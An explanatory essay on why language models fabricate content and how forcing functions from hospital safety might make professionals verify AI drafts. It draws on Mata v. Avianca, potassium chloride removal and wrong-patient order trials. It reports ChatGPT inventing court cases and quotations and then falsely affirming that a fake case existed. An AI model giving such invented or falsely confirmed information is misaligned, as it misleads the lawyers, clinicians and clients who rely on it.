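# Forcing functions and interface design against unverified AI output in high-stakes work

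## How invented AI content gets into professional work

Lawyers, doctors and researchers use large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to draft briefs, visit notes and papers. Some of the output is fabricated content, commonly called "hallucination", which states as fact something with no basis in the source or the world. A chatbot may supply a judgment that no court issued, or a draft note may record an examination that no doctor carried out. The professional who signs the document is responsible for it and is supposed to catch any fabrications before signing, but often nobody catches them.

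One possible remedy is the forcing function, an idea from equipment design and hospital safety. It is a design feature that prevents a task from continuing until a condition is met, or that makes a given error impossible. Whether it can help with AI output depends on how invented content arises and why competent readers miss it.

### Why false text can read so well

A language model learns from a huge body of text which strings of words are likely, and it writes by producing likely ones. This works well for things that follow a pattern, such as spelling, but badly for arbitrary facts, such as birthdays. A person's name doesn't predict their birthday, so if the date appeared only once in training, or never, the model has little to go on except what birthdays look like. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, show that such errors arise even when the training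 text contains no mistakes. If a fifth of the birthdays in that text appear exactly once, a model that has completed only its first stage of training should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. Later training can reduce the problem, but most tests of models award a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score and never lowers it. When the researchers asked one model for Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew, three attempts produced three different wrong dates. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) reports that the people whose ratings steer later training also encourage guessing, because they often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones.

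Fluency matters because readers have long used it to judge the quality of work. Kostakos (2026), in *Ignore the Writing*, describes how academic reviewers took clear prose as a sign of clear thought, which did little harm while good prose was hard to produce. Similarly, a partner reading a junior lawyer's memo can use clumsy paragraphs and half-finished citations to spot weak work. A model's output is equally polished whether or not the content is sound. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that among manuscripts written with AI help, the usual positive link between complex writing and success in peer review turned negative.

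Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "Made with AI"*, tested the effect on 81 lay readers, who scored short scholarly texts from 0 (completely fabricated) to 10 (completely factual). Some of the texts were fluent inventions by the researchers, including one about silk-making under a fictional "Hua Dynasty". With no label or other cue on the page, readers gave the inventions an average of 6.28 and the true text 5.78, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The experiment excluded people who knew the subjects, and in the condition without cues the true text was about quantum computing while the false ones were about silk and matcha, so the topic may have affected the scores. Still, one participant remarked that the texts were "believable and well written", a standard that almost any AI output will meet.

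### Four kinds of error

Inventions differ in what a reader must do to catch them. The simplest is a citation to a case, paper or record that does not exist. A clerk can catch it as well as a judge can, by looking it up in a database and checking that both the name and the citation match. A search on the volume and page number alone may lead to a real decision in a different dispute.

An unsupported claim cites a real source for something that the source doesn't support. This is harder to catch than an invented source because a successful lookup is reassuring but shows little more than that the source exists. Someone has to open the source, find the passage and know enough to judge whether it supports the claim.

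There may be no document to check an invented observation against. Suppose an AI-drafted note states that a patient's lungs were clear when nobody listened to them. The reader can compare the note with a recording of the visit or with the memory of someone who was in the room, but neither is fully reliable. A doctor can examine a chest silently, so silence on the recording does not prove that the exam was skipped, and memory fades over a day of appointments.

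AI drafts can also omit important information. If a patient mentioned chest pain and the draft leaves it out, every sentence in the draft may still be true. An omission is not strictly fabricated content, but the same reader has to catch it, and nothing in the draft shows that something is missing. The reader can only find it by going through the recording or the record and checking that each important item appears in the draft.

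### Mata v. Avianca

Court papers from *Mata v. Avianca*, a federal case in New York, document one set of invented content from the first request to the penalty. Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying that a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight to New York. In January 2023 Avianca asked the court to dismiss the claim because it missed the two-year limit in the Montreal Convention, the treaty on international air travel. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted to argue that Avianca's own bankruptcy had stopped the clock. He worked in state courts and did not know this area of law. He also could not appear in that federal court, so a colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed and filed what Schwartz wrote.

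Their firm subscribed to one legal database, Fastcase, but Schwartz could not run full searches of federal cases on it. *Memorandum of Law* (Maulsby, Minkoff and Alger, 2023), the brief that counsel for Schwartz and the firm later wrote in their defence, attributes this to a billing error. Schwartz turned to ChatGPT, which he took for a kind of "super search engine".

Judge Castel's *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023) sets out the requests from the chat log. Schwartz first asked for an argument that the bankruptcy paused the time limit. The output stated that it did, but cited no cases. He then typed "provide case law in support", "show me specific holdings" and "show me more cases". Each request presupposed that such cases existed, and each produced invented ones, with citations, summaries and what Maulsby and colleagues called "very favorable quotations". He never got the full text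 of a decision. ChatGPT's homepage carried a notice that it "may occasionally generate incorrect information", but his lawyers argued that the same could be said of almost any web search.

The obvious time to check the cases was before filing, and Schwartz knew of free websites where he could look up decisions by citation. He confirmed two of the cases on Fastcase, but when he searched for *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, he "couldn't find it". It is unclear from his testimony whether he searched for it before the first filing or only before the second one, in April, but either way he did not disclose the result.

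LoDuca, the next safeguard, signed the filing under penalty of perjury on 1 March after reading it for "flow" and grammatical errors. He trusted his colleague of more than twenty-five years and therefore did not open any of the cases. Language models reliably produce fluent, grammatical text, so his review was unlikely to catch invented cases.

Two weeks later Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find most of the cases, and that the few they had found did not support the argument. LoDuca forwarded their reply to Schwartz without reading it. Schwartz did read it, but he remembered thinking that "ChatGPT is finding that case somewhere" and that it might be unpublished or difficult to access.

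The court searched for the decisions itself, could not find several of them, and on 11 and 12 April ordered LoDuca to file copies of nine. An order for copies does not reliably expose invented cases, because a language model can also write the judgments. Schwartz printed two of the nine from Fastcase, went back to ChatGPT for six, and reported that he could not locate the last. LoDuca looked over and signed the affidavit that Schwartz had prepared.

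The six fake decisions had captions, docket numbers and the names of real judges, but reading them exposed the fabrication. *Varghese* begins with a claim for one man's wrongful death and continues with another man's complaint about an overbooked flight. *Petersen v. Iran Air* cites itself as precedent. Castel called the legal analysis in *Varghese* "gibberish" and found unsupported claims in it as well as nonexistent sources. It cites four real decisions, two of them from the Supreme Court, that do not discuss the federal bankruptcy stay, the automatic halt to lawsuits on which Schwartz's argument rested.

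At some point Schwartz also asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was a real case. According to the output, it was real and available in the commercial databases Westlaw and LexisNexis. His accounts of when and why he asked conflict. Asking could not have helped him, because verification means checking a statement against something other than the AI output.

The court received the first admission on 25 May, when Schwartz (2023) listed the six invented cases in *Affidavit* and accepted the fault for "not confirming the sources". On 22 June Judge Castel imposed a joint penalty of $5,000 on the two lawyers and their firm, and ordered them to write to their client and to each judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion. He was punishing more than the original mistake, because he also found bad faith in the lawyers' false statements and in their "conscious avoidance" of facts that pointed to the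 truth. He wrote that matters would look quite different if they had owned up in March or April.

Schwartz's claim that he could not imagine a chatbot inventing cases served his defence, and the judge rejected part of it, so ignorance explains only some of what happened. Avianca's lawyers and the court, who had no stake in the cases being real, exposed the inventions with simple searches. Litigation gives an opponent a reason to check, but most medical notes have no reader with a similar reason.

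### Doubting, checking and relying

Schwartz relied on the cases even though his opponent had warned him and his own search had failed. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of research on how people handle wrong answers from AI, distinguishes between skepticism, verification and reliance. Skepticism is recognising that an answer may be inaccurate or may need checking. Verification is checking it against at least one other source. The review counts attempted and successful verification separately, because people can check and still miss the error. Reliance is whether the answer affects the decision.

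Skepticism, verification and reliance can each occur without the other two. A doctor who thinks a suggested dose looks odd, closes the window and prescribes from her own knowledge is skeptical, but neither verifies the dose nor relies on it. A paralegal who looks up every citation because office routine requires it verifies without any particular doubt, and if the partner then cuts the argument for length, nobody relies on it. Reliance alone is the dangerous case, as when a manager pastes a chatbot's summary of a contract into a letter without suspecting or checking anything. Combinations are also common. Schwartz tried to verify *Varghese* by searching for it, and he continued to rely on it even though the search turned up a true warning.

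Overreliance is accepting AI output that is wrong. Experiments can count how often this happens. One possible cause is automation bias, the tendency to give an automated system's output more weight than it deserves, and so to stop looking for contrary evidence or to discount it. Readers may also accept a wrong answer because they are tired or hurried. Zhang and colleagues warn that even a display meant to show evidence could encourage automation bias, if users go from reading the text to "scanning for the green bar". The aim is appropriate reliance, which means accepting correct output and rejecting wrong output. A person who rejects everything also avoids overreliance, but gets no use from the tool.

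Knowing that models invent things does not make people check the output. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people, nearly all in Germany, Switzerland and Austria. Of those who used language models, 82% already knew about hallucinations and 68% said they had encountered one, yet about half reported that their trust had not changed. These are self-reported attitudes from a sample recruited partly through the researchers' university, and they are weak evidence of what people do at work. On behaviour, the paper cites a global study by the accounting firm KPMG and the University of Melbourne, in which 66% of employees relied on AI output without verifying its accuracy.

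Most experiments record only whether people rely on AI output. Blanchard and colleagues list 18 studies and mark whether each one examines skepticism, verification or reliance. All 18 cover reliance, and ten cover nothing else. Six also cover verification and two also cover skepticism, so none follows a person from doubt through checking to decision. This limits what anyone can conclude about a safeguard. If users accept fewer wrong answers after an interface change, they may have checked more and found the errors, or they may have grown wary of everything. An employer choosing between two designs needs to know which, because wariness wears off and, while it lasts, leads users to reject correct answers.

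The reviewers also point out that invented material keeps reaching courts, with 1,434 cases in one public database by mid-May 2026. They suggest that awareness, policies and general warnings may not be enough where verification "remains optional, burdensome, or easy to bypass". All three faults are in how the work is set up, which people can change. Schwartz could copy a citation from a chatbot into a brief, and LoDuca could sign and file it, without either of them opening the case, because no step in the work depended on opening it. Can the interface or the process ensure that the check happens, without relying on the person's vigilance?

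## What counts as a forcing function

The term comes from Donald Norman, whose *The Design of Everyday Things* (2013) describes forcing functions as situations in which "failure at one stage prevents the next step from happening". One of his examples is a car that will not start without its key, so nobody has to remind the driver to bring it.

Norman takes three forms of forcing function from safety engineering. An interlock makes people do things in the right order. Opening the door of a microwave oven cuts the power, so nobody can reach inside while it is running. Lockton notes in *Forcing functions* that most cash machines also have an interlock, which holds back the money until the customer has taken the card. A lock-in keeps an operation going when someone tries to stop it too early. If a user tries to close a program without saving, a message appears and the program stays open until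 the user answers. A lockout keeps people away from a danger or prevents an event. In many American public buildings, a gate across the stairs at ground level stops people fleeing a fire from running down into the basement.

Forcing functions also get in the way of people who are doing nothing wrong, and Norman warns that many users will disable them. The stair gate is a compromise that makes people notice they are leaving the ground floor without being such a nuisance that they prop it open. Someone who wants to reach the basement still can, so not all of Norman's examples make the error impossible.

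### How the idea reached hospitals

Lucian Leape brought Norman's term to a medical audience. In *Error in Medicine*, Leape (1994) defined forcing functions as devices that "make it impossible to act without meeting a precondition". His hospital example was drug-ordering software that blocks orders for a lethal overdose or for a drug to which the patient has a known allergy.

Leape argued against what he called the perfectibility model, the belief that well-trained, motivated staff will not make errors. Hospitals that held this belief responded to errors with blame and more training. Leape drew on psychological research that separates slips from mistakes. A mistake is an error of conscious thought, such as applying the wrong rule. A slip is a lapse of attention during a task someone is doing more or less automatically. Training does little to prevent slips because the person already knows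 what to do.

Leape wrote that if a nurse gave a drug to the wrong patient, the hospital would typically tell her to double-check next time. It was unlikely to question a system in which "safety is contingent on inspection by an individual" at the last step. Peter LoDuca had the inspector's role when he signed the *Mata* brief, and so does a doctor who signs an AI-drafted note.

### Potassium chloride

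The standard hospital example is concentrated potassium chloride. Patients with low potassium need the drug, usually as a dilute drip, but injecting it undiluted can stop the heart. Hospitals used to keep small ampoules of the concentrate on ordinary wards, where nurses diluted it themselves.

The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care's *High Risk Medication Alert* (2021), which reissues a warning from 2003, describes three kinds of error with potassium chloride. First, staff can pick up the wrong ampoule. When one patient complained that the tube in her hand was becoming painful, a staff member meant to flush it with saline but used an ampoule of potassium chloride. The patient stopped breathing within minutes and died. Second, staff can confuse two drugs in their minds. They often give potassium to patients who take the diuretic frusemide, so someone who means to fetch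 frusemide may fetch potassium. Third, staff can prepare the drip badly. In one case, someone added two ampoules to a running drip without mixing the solution, and the patient's heart stopped.

The danger was well known, but knowing about it could not help the person flushing the tube, who thought the ampoule held salt water. A warning label could have helped if that person had read it. *Pharmacists' Role in Preventing Medication Errors with Potassium Chloride* (U and Hyland, 2002) reports that staff often confused potassium with sterile water and salt water, which came in containers of the same 10 mL size. Assaf Harofeh, a large Israeli hospital, stored its potassium concentrate in separate cupboards with a high-alert sticker but still recorded several adverse events, according to *Introducing a change in hospital policy using FMEA methodology* (Ofek, Magnezi and colleagues, 2016).

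The Australian alert traces all three errors to a single cause, keeping the ampoules on the ward. Its main recommendation is to remove them and supply ready-mixed bags. Leape, whom the reissued alert quotes, called this one of the best examples he knew of a forcing function, "a procedure that makes a certain type of error impossible". If the cupboard holds no concentrate, nobody can take it out by mistake, however tired or distracted they are.

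Removal also protects patients when staff have never heard of the problem. Lankshear, Sheldon, Lowson and colleagues (2005), in *Evaluation of the Implementation of the Alert*, visited 207 clinical areas in 20 hospital trusts after a similar British alert. They found unauthorised stock in only five areas, although 30% of the junior doctors they interviewed knew about the alert.

Some hospitals can remove the drug more completely than others. In *Fatal Potassium Error*, Brauer (1987) reports that his hospital withdrew the vials even from operating rooms and intensive care after a patient died from an injection of potassium given in place of a diuretic. The hospital could do this because its pharmacy prepared drips around the clock. Many pharmacies close at night, and some patients need potassium very quickly. *Best practices for safe handling of products containing concentrated potassium*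 (Tubman, Majumdar and colleagues, 2005) cites a 1997 survey of American hospitals in which 72% of intensive care units and 59% of emergency departments still stocked the concentrate. The Australian alert allows critical areas to keep it after a risk assessment.

Mix-ups with potassium ampoules continue where the ampoules remain available. *Evaluating the Severity of Reported Potassium-Related Errors* (Kurttila, Saano and Laaksonen, 2026) covers 440 potassium incidents that Finnish intensive care staff reported between 2007 and 2017. In 90 of them, someone had picked up a potassium ampoule instead of another medicine. Reporting was voluntary, so the figures do not show how often this happens.

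People can also bring concentrated potassium chloride back to the bedside. AHRQ PSNet's *Administration of concentrated potassium chloride for injection during a code* (2021), an entry on a US government safety site, records a report of an error with the drug during an emergency resuscitation. The hospital stored its vials only in the pharmacy, according to HCL's *Asking These Questions Can Save a Life!*, a notice about the same case. A pharmacist asked for a vial, which was delivered to the room, and after a series of misunderstandings someone injected it undiluted. The patient died. Keeping vials off the ward prevents people from taking the concentrate by accident, but it did not prevent this error because the team had asked for the drug.

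Ofek and colleagues list several risks of the ready-mixed bags, including that the glucose in some could harm diabetic patients and that a cupboard full of unfamiliar bags could confuse staff. In their audit, one doctor had, out of habit, ordered a strength that the new bags did not come in. The nurse followed the order, although a very similar bag was available and the patient did not need the concentrate. Manufacturers can also make mistakes. ISMP's *Warning: Overwrap Labeled Potassium Chloride* (2025) concerns bags whose outer wrapping was labeled with a quarter of the strength that might be inside.

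The case that removal saved lives rests mainly on reasoning. Tubman and colleagues searched 2,533 records and retrieved 238 papers, but found no study that had tested removal or any of the other usual advice on potassium. The 2021 death was the first of its kind in 14 years that the Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), an American non-profit, had reported on. That is encouraging, but hospitals choose whether to report to ISMP. The reasoning is strong that removal prevents staff from picking up an ampoule by mistake. It is weaker on the overall effect, which also depends on delays in emergencies and on errors with the new bags.

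### Connectors that do not fit

Some forcing functions work through the shape of a part. A hospital patient may have one tube running into a vein and another into the stomach, and liquid food must not go into the vein. ECRI's *Implement High-Leverage and Layered Risk-Reduction Strategies Using ISMP's Hierarchy of Effectiveness* (2026) gives the example of ENFit syringes, which staff use for feeding tubes and oral medicines and which do not connect to the ports on intravenous lines. NRFit syringes, used for injections around the spine and nerves, do not connect to those ports either.

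A nurse who tries to connect a feeding syringe to the wrong tube finds out at once, without reading anything, because it doesn't fit. But the connector only blocks mismatched shapes, so the correct syringe will still fit if someone has filled it with the wrong drug.

### Ranking safety measures

Safety organisations often rank measures by how much they depend on people being careful. Two American rankings come from the National Center for Patient Safety (NCPS), part of the Department of Veterans Affairs, and from ISMP, whose ranking ECRI publishes. They agree on where to rank forcing functions, policies and training, but agree less on the measures in between.

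| Measure | NCPS ranking | ISMP ranking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Forcing functions | Stronger | High |
| Standard equipment or procedures | Stronger | Medium |
| Software and automation | Intermediate | High |
| Redundancy | Intermediate | Medium |
| Checklists | Intermediate | Medium |
| Double checks | Weaker | Medium |
| Warnings | Weaker | Medium |
| Policies | Weaker | Low |
| Training | Weaker | Low |

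The strongest NCPS group also includes measures that are not forcing functions, such as visible support from leaders, so a hospital can report a "stronger action" without making any error harder to commit. The Minnesota Department of Health's *Mistake Proofing Intervention Effectiveness Hierarchy* splits that group in two, with interlocks under "Poka-Yoke", a Japanese term for mistake-proofing, and leadership under "Other".

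ECRI attributes ISMP's ranking to "the science of human factors engineering", the study of how people work with equipment. The reasoning is that everyone's attention lapses, so a measure that works without attention should be more reliable. Neither ranking comes from trials that compared the measures.

Liberati, Peerally and Dixon-Woods (2017), in *Learning from high risk industries may not be straightforward*, question whether such rankings suit healthcare. They used a ranking from workplace safety to sort 42 safety measures planned by teams at four British hospitals, and 35 fell into one of its weakest categories. The researchers suspected that the ranking was at fault, though the teams may have chosen badly. A label such as "training" covers both a lecture and a realistic team simulation, which are unlikely to work equally well. The ranking also ignores whether a measure fits the problem.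 If staff don't know how to carry out a procedure, teaching them may do more than new equipment. Nor does the ranking consider whether senior staff support a measure and colleagues accept it, which can determine whether anyone uses it.

ISMP's own examples show that a check's rating can depend on how it is labelled. ISMP rates an independent double check before staff give a high-risk drug as medium, but a rule that two pharmacy workers must double-check children's medicines as low.

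Peerally, who co-wrote the 2017 critique of the rankings, later led a study that used the Veterans Affairs ranking to grade recommendations by England's national safety investigators. *From safety science to operational reality* (Peerally, Sutton and colleagues, 2026) rated 36 of the 39 recommendations weak, three intermediate and none strong. Investigators said they had softened some recommendations because the receiving organisations called the originals unachievable. This helps to explain why weak measures are so common, but the study did not test whether they fail. The rankings are most persuasive for slips, where the person intends the right action and fails only through inattention, but they are a poor guide to whether a particular warning or interlock will work.

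### Warnings, defaults, checklists, friction and policies

Vincristine is a cancer drug that must go into a vein and is usually fatal if someone injects it into the fluid around the spine. ISMP recommends ordering software that does not let anyone change the route from intravenous. This hard stop, a block that the user cannot pass alone, is a forcing function because the software will not accept the dangerous order.

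With a warning, the software would display a message that the spinal route is deadly and then accept the order anyway. A default would fill in "intravenous", which protects patients whose doctors leave the field alone, but a doctor could still change it. A checklist would require someone to look at the route and tick a box, but people can tick boxes without looking. Friction might mean hiding the other routes in a second menu, so that choosing one takes longer. A hospital policy could forbid the spinal route, but the software would still accept it from anyone who had forgotten the policy or never read it.

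These other measures can still prevent harm, and they suit cases where the unusual choice is sometimes right. A hard stop on spinal vincristine is easy to justify because there is no good reason to give the drug spinally. Most orders are less clear-cut, and in hospital trials of electronic alerts, software has blocked orders that patients needed.

### Clicks, signatures and waits

Some measures look like forcing functions because the task stops until the user does something. For example, a program may not export an AI-drafted brief until the lawyer clicks "I have checked the citations". Norman's definition seems to cover this. His own example of a lock-in is the message about unsaved work, which a user can dismiss with one click and lose the work. He counts it because the user cannot exit without either saving or consciously choosing not to.

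Norman also admits that he now relies on that message. He no longer saves his work before closing a program, because he knows he can save it when the message appears. His habit is harmless because the button he presses automatically saves the file, whereas an automatic click on the citation message lets an unchecked brief through. Lockton puts confirmations under a separate heading, "Extra step", which seems the better place for the citation message.

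A required signature has a similar weakness. If a court refuses unsigned papers, lawyers cannot forget to sign, but LoDuca signed without opening a single case. A signature may make people more careful by exposing them to punishment, but then they check because they fear punishment, not because the signature forces them to. A compulsory ten-second wait gives readers time to check a citation, but they can spend it answering an email instead.

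Each of the three forces a click, a name or a delay, but none forces verification. A useful test of a safeguard described as a forcing function is whether someone can meet its condition while the error is still there. A user can click a button under a list of invented cases, for example, whereas removing concentrate from a cupboard makes it impossible to take any from there.

Railways have faced this problem with the dead man's switch, which stops a train if the driver lets go of a control. The switch is meant to detect whether the driver is conscious, but it responds to pressure. Norman reports that some operators of such equipment tied the control down or put a weight on the pedal. Designers responded with controls that need medium pressure or repeated presses, and with systems that require the operator to answer questions. These are harder to defeat, but they still detect only signs of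 alertness.

The hospital staff who picked up the wrong ampoule wanted the right drug and had no reason to defeat the safeguard, unlike the operators who tied down the switch. A lawyer with a filing due in an hour may be eager to get past a screen, and Steven Schwartz had reason to hope that his cases were real. A design that works well against slips may therefore do worse against people who are in a hurry or want a particular answer.

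"Cognitive forcing" is weaker than a forcing function, despite the similar name. Pat Croskerry, a Canadian emergency physician, wrote in the early 2000s about "cognitive forcing strategies", habits that doctors could adopt to guard against errors in diagnosis. A doctor who finds one broken bone, for example, might make it a rule to look for a second before stopping, but nothing prevents the doctor from skipping the search. AI researchers now use the term for interface steps meant to make people think, such as giving their own answer before they see the machine's. Users can still type a careless answer when the software requires one.

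### What a gate for text could test

The feeding syringe works because the wrong port has a different shape, so the syringe doesn't fit. The connector prevents the error without any information about the patient or the nurse's intentions. Text has no comparable physical difference, so an invented court judgment looks like a real one on the page.

Leape's ordering software shows how a forcing function can work on information. It can block a drug the patient is allergic to because a computer can compare the drug named in the order with the allergies listed in the patient's record. If nobody has recorded the allergy, the order goes through.

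A gate for AI text similarly needs a property that a machine can test, or that a person can test through a required act. Citations are the easiest to test. A program can look up a case's name and number in a database and refuse the document if they don't match. This check would have stopped *Varghese*, but it would let through a claim that cites a real judgment that doesn't support it.

An invented examination is even harder to catch, because no test of the note alone can reveal it. The gate would need evidence from outside the note, or it would have to require the doctor to do something, such as enter the finding before the AI draft appears. A gate against omissions would also need outside evidence.

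A required act is a weaker condition than a database match, because software can record only the visible part of the act. For example, it can record that a lawyer opened a judgment, and perhaps that she copied out the passage she relies on, but not whether she understood it. Requiring her to copy the passage is still better than requiring her to click "I have checked", because she can't copy from a judgment she can't find. But the software must compare the passage with a copy of the judgment from a legal database, or she could paste in text that a chatbot wrote.

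## What hospitals learned from confirmations, re-entry and hard stops

Some of the best evidence on checks in hospital software concerns wrong-patient orders, in which a doctor chooses a drug or test for one patient but enters it in another patient's electronic record. This is usually a slip, since the doctor knows whom she means to treat. The order also tends to look normal. A common painkiller at a common dose would suit many patients on a ward, so a colleague who reads the wrong record may see nothing strange in it. Researchers have tried several designs against this error and have mostly counted it the same way, so their results are better evidence of what works than the rankings of safety measures are.

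### Counting wrong-patient orders

Staff seldom report these errors. An earlier estimate based on voluntary reports was nine a year in an average hospital, according to *Our Impact*, a Columbia University page about its patient safety research. Jason Adelman and colleagues found far more by searching ordering software logs for mistakes that clinicians had corrected themselves. Their measure, called retract-and-reorder, counts cases in which a clinician places an order, cancels it within ten minutes, and places it for a different patient within the next ten minutes. This pattern suggests that the clinician noticed the mistake and moved the order to the right patient.

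To see how often that was true, the researchers telephoned clinicians soon after the software flagged their orders. Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues (2013), in *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders*, confirmed 170 of 223 flagged events, or 76%, as wrong-patient orders. They estimated that clinicians in four hospitals placed 5,246 such orders in 2009. According to Columbia, that is 58 per 100,000 orders, and one clinician in six made the error at least once that year.

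The phone calls also showed that interruptions explained 80.6% of the errors, while doctors clicking on the name next to the one they wanted explained only 10.6% (Spector, Grauer and colleagues, 2026, *A framework for developing, validating, and utilizing automated measures of order errors*). Focus groups and surveys had suggested that such clicks were the cause. An interrupted doctor may, for example, open one patient's record, answer a nurse's question about another, and turn back to the screen with the second patient in mind.

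Spector and colleagues have extended the method to other errors, such as a wrong dose, frequency or route. The software flags an order that a clinician cancels and quickly replaces for the same patient with one detail changed. In a preliminary test on wrong frequencies, 130 of 151 flagged events (86%) were real errors. Some changes are ambiguous. Changing an insulin order from 29 units to 30 may only reflect what is available, whereas changing it from 3 to 30 probably corrects a mistake.

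The measure counts only errors that somebody noticed and undid within minutes, so it misses those that reached the patient. Spector and colleagues argue that near misses arise in the same way as harmful errors and are up to 100 times as common, so a trial can collect enough of them to compare two designs. That is reasonable, but a safeguard could still mainly prevent mistakes that doctors would have caught anyway.

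A similar count would be harder to make for AI drafts. A doctor who deletes a sentence from a draft note may be removing a fabrication or just shortening the note, and she won't edit a fabrication she doesn't notice.

### Clicking, typing and waiting

Adelman and colleagues used their measure in a randomized trial of 4,028 clinicians from December 2010 to June 2011. One group ordered as usual. A second group saw the patient's name, sex and age when they opened the order screen, and had to click once to confirm that this was the right person. A third group had to type the patient's initials, sex and age before they could reach the order screen.

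Over 901,776 ordering sessions, the click cut the odds of a retract-and-reorder event by 16% (plausible range 2% to 28%), and typing the details cut them by 40% (29% to 50%). The ranges don't overlap, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference. Columbia's account gives 41% for typing, probably because of rounding.

AHRQ PSNet's *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders* (2014), a summary of the trial, calls the re-entry a forcing function, but it is an imperfect one. If a doctor has the wrong record open and types the details of the patient she has in mind, the system will stop her unless the two patients' details match. If she copies the details from the screen, she can proceed in the wrong record. Like any confirmation, the click is an even weaker safeguard.

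The usual explanation for the difference is that people can acknowledge information without taking it in, but have to think at least briefly to produce it. To type a patient's age and initials, a doctor has to recall the patient or look up the details, and either may reveal the mismatch. *Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department* (2016) describes an eight-week project that required initials and birth year and cut near misses by 35%. Doctors there told the project team that the prompt made them realize they had the wrong patient before they had typed anything. These remarks were informal, but they suggest that asking for the details helped prevent errors, whether or not the software compared them with the record.

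Time may also explain part of it, since typing takes longer than clicking. *Intercepting Wrong-Patient Orders in a Computerized Provider Order Entry System* (Green, Hripcsak and colleagues, 2015) studied a dialog box in five emergency departments that required no typing but made doctors wait 2.5 seconds before confirming the patient's identity. Wrong-patient orders immediately fell by 30%, from 2.0 to 1.4 per 1,000 orders according to NEJM Journal Watch. That is a larger cut than Adelman's click achieved without a delay. The comparison is loose, because Green and colleagues compared periods before and after the change instead of assigning doctors at random, and their departments started with a much higher error rate. The drop did persist when they used hospital inpatients as a parallel control.

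Two years later the rate was still 24.8% below its starting point. Doctors had seen the box many times by then and it still helped, although some of the benefit may have worn off. They looked at it for 4.2 seconds on average, well beyond the compulsory delay.

Requiring a response did not make alerts more effective in a trial on a different kind of error. Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010), in *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response*, tested warnings about prescribing warfarin, which slows blood clotting, together with anti-inflammatory painkillers, which can also cause bleeding. Some of the 1,963 clinicians received a standard passive alert, while the others had to respond to theirs. Clinicians refrained from reordering the drug after 28% of the passive alerts and 25% of those that required a response. Unlike a doctor who has ordered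 for the wrong patient and is glad to find out, a doctor who has chosen both drugs on purpose has no slip to discover and can answer the alert and carry on.

Re-entry works only if the doctor already knows the right answer. A lawyer who has never read a case doesn't have that knowledge, so if an AI draft made up the citation, having him retype it would only make him copy the error.

### Open records, photographs and names

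Adelman's group later tested whether letting clinicians open only one patient's record at a time prevents mix-ups. American guidance had recommended this restriction based on expert opinion. *Effect of Restriction of the Number of Concurrently Open Records* (2019) reports a trial that randomly assigned 3,356 clinicians, who placed 12.1 million orders, to a limit of either one open record or four. Wrong-patient orders occurred in 90.7 per 100,000 sessions under the one-record limit and 88.0 under the four-record limit, a difference that chance could easily explain.

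One possible reason is that clinicians who could open four records had only one open in 66% of their sessions, so the limit changed little for them. But this explains less in the emergency departments, where the figure was 34.5% and the error rates were still almost the same, at 157.8 with the limit and 161.3 without it. The phone interviews suggest another reason. If interruptions cause most of these errors, the limit may not prevent them, because a doctor can return to the one open record while thinking about another patient. The restriction was a lockout, a type of safeguard that safety rankings place near the top, but it probably failed because it didn't block the main cause of the errors.

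Two other changes add no work for the person placing the order. One is to show the patient's photograph at the top of the record. Salmasian, Blanchfield and colleagues (2020), in *Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record*, examined 2.6 million orders from an emergency department in Boston, where registration staff had begun photographing patients on arrival. Retract-and-reorder events occurred in 133 of every 100,000 orders with a photograph displayed and 186 of every 100,000 without one.

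Nobody had assigned the photographs at random, and staff photographed the sickest patients less often. This probably made the photographs look less effective than they were, because the sickest patients also had fewer wrong-patient orders. After adjusting for this and other differences, the researchers found 43% lower odds of an error with a photograph, compared with 28% before adjustment. Across the whole hospital the reduction was smaller, at 23%. Rzewnicki, Kanvinde and colleagues (2024), in *Association of patient photographs and reduced retract-and-reorder events*, found 40% lower odds in a children's hospital system.

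The other change gives newborns more distinctive temporary names. Hospitals often register babies before their parents have named them, so an intensive care unit may have a Babygirl Jackson, a Babygirl Johnson and a Babygirl Jones. Columbia describes a 50-bed unit that put the mother's first name into the baby's, as in "Wendysgirl Jackson". The odds of a near-miss wrong-patient order fell by 36%. This was a before-and-after study, so other changes in the unit may have contributed. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, has required distinct newborn names since January 2019.

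AHRQ PSNet's *Evaluating Serial Strategies for Preventing Wrong-Patient Orders in the NICU* summarizes a seven-year study in which distinct names and re-entry together cut wrong-patient errors in neonatal intensive care by 61.1%.

Photographs and names did about as well as re-entry, even though they are not forcing functions. They seem to work by making similar things look different where the doctor is already looking, which suggests that a design can prevent slips without stopping the user.

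### What each prevented error costs

A few seconds of typing is a small burden for one doctor, but the total depends on how often the prompt appears and how rare the error is:

Hours per error avoided = (seconds per check × number of checks) ÷ (3,600 × errors avoided)

At Columbia's rate, 58 of every 100,000 orders go to the wrong patient, and a 41% cut would prevent about 24 of these errors. *Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department* reports that Adelman's re-entry takes 6.6 seconds. If doctors had to do this for every order, they would spend about 183 hours typing per 100,000 orders, or nearly eight hours for each error prevented.

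That figure is too high for Adelman's design, because the prompt appeared once per ordering session, and doctors often place several orders in one session. ECRI's *Two Interventions to Reduce Wrong-Patient CPOE Orders* (2012) reports 3,281,544 orders in the trial period. There were 901,776 sessions, so each averaged about 3.6 orders. At that rate, a hundred thousand orders would require about 27,500 re-entries, and the time spent would fall to roughly two hours per error. Practice may reduce it further. In the eight-week emergency department project, re-entry added 6.2 seconds at first but only 4.0 for doctors who knew the system better.

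| How often doctors re-enter the details | Hours of typing per 100,000 orders | Hours per wrong order avoided |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Every order, 6.6 seconds | 183 | 7.7 |
| Every session, 6.6 seconds | 50 | 2.1 |
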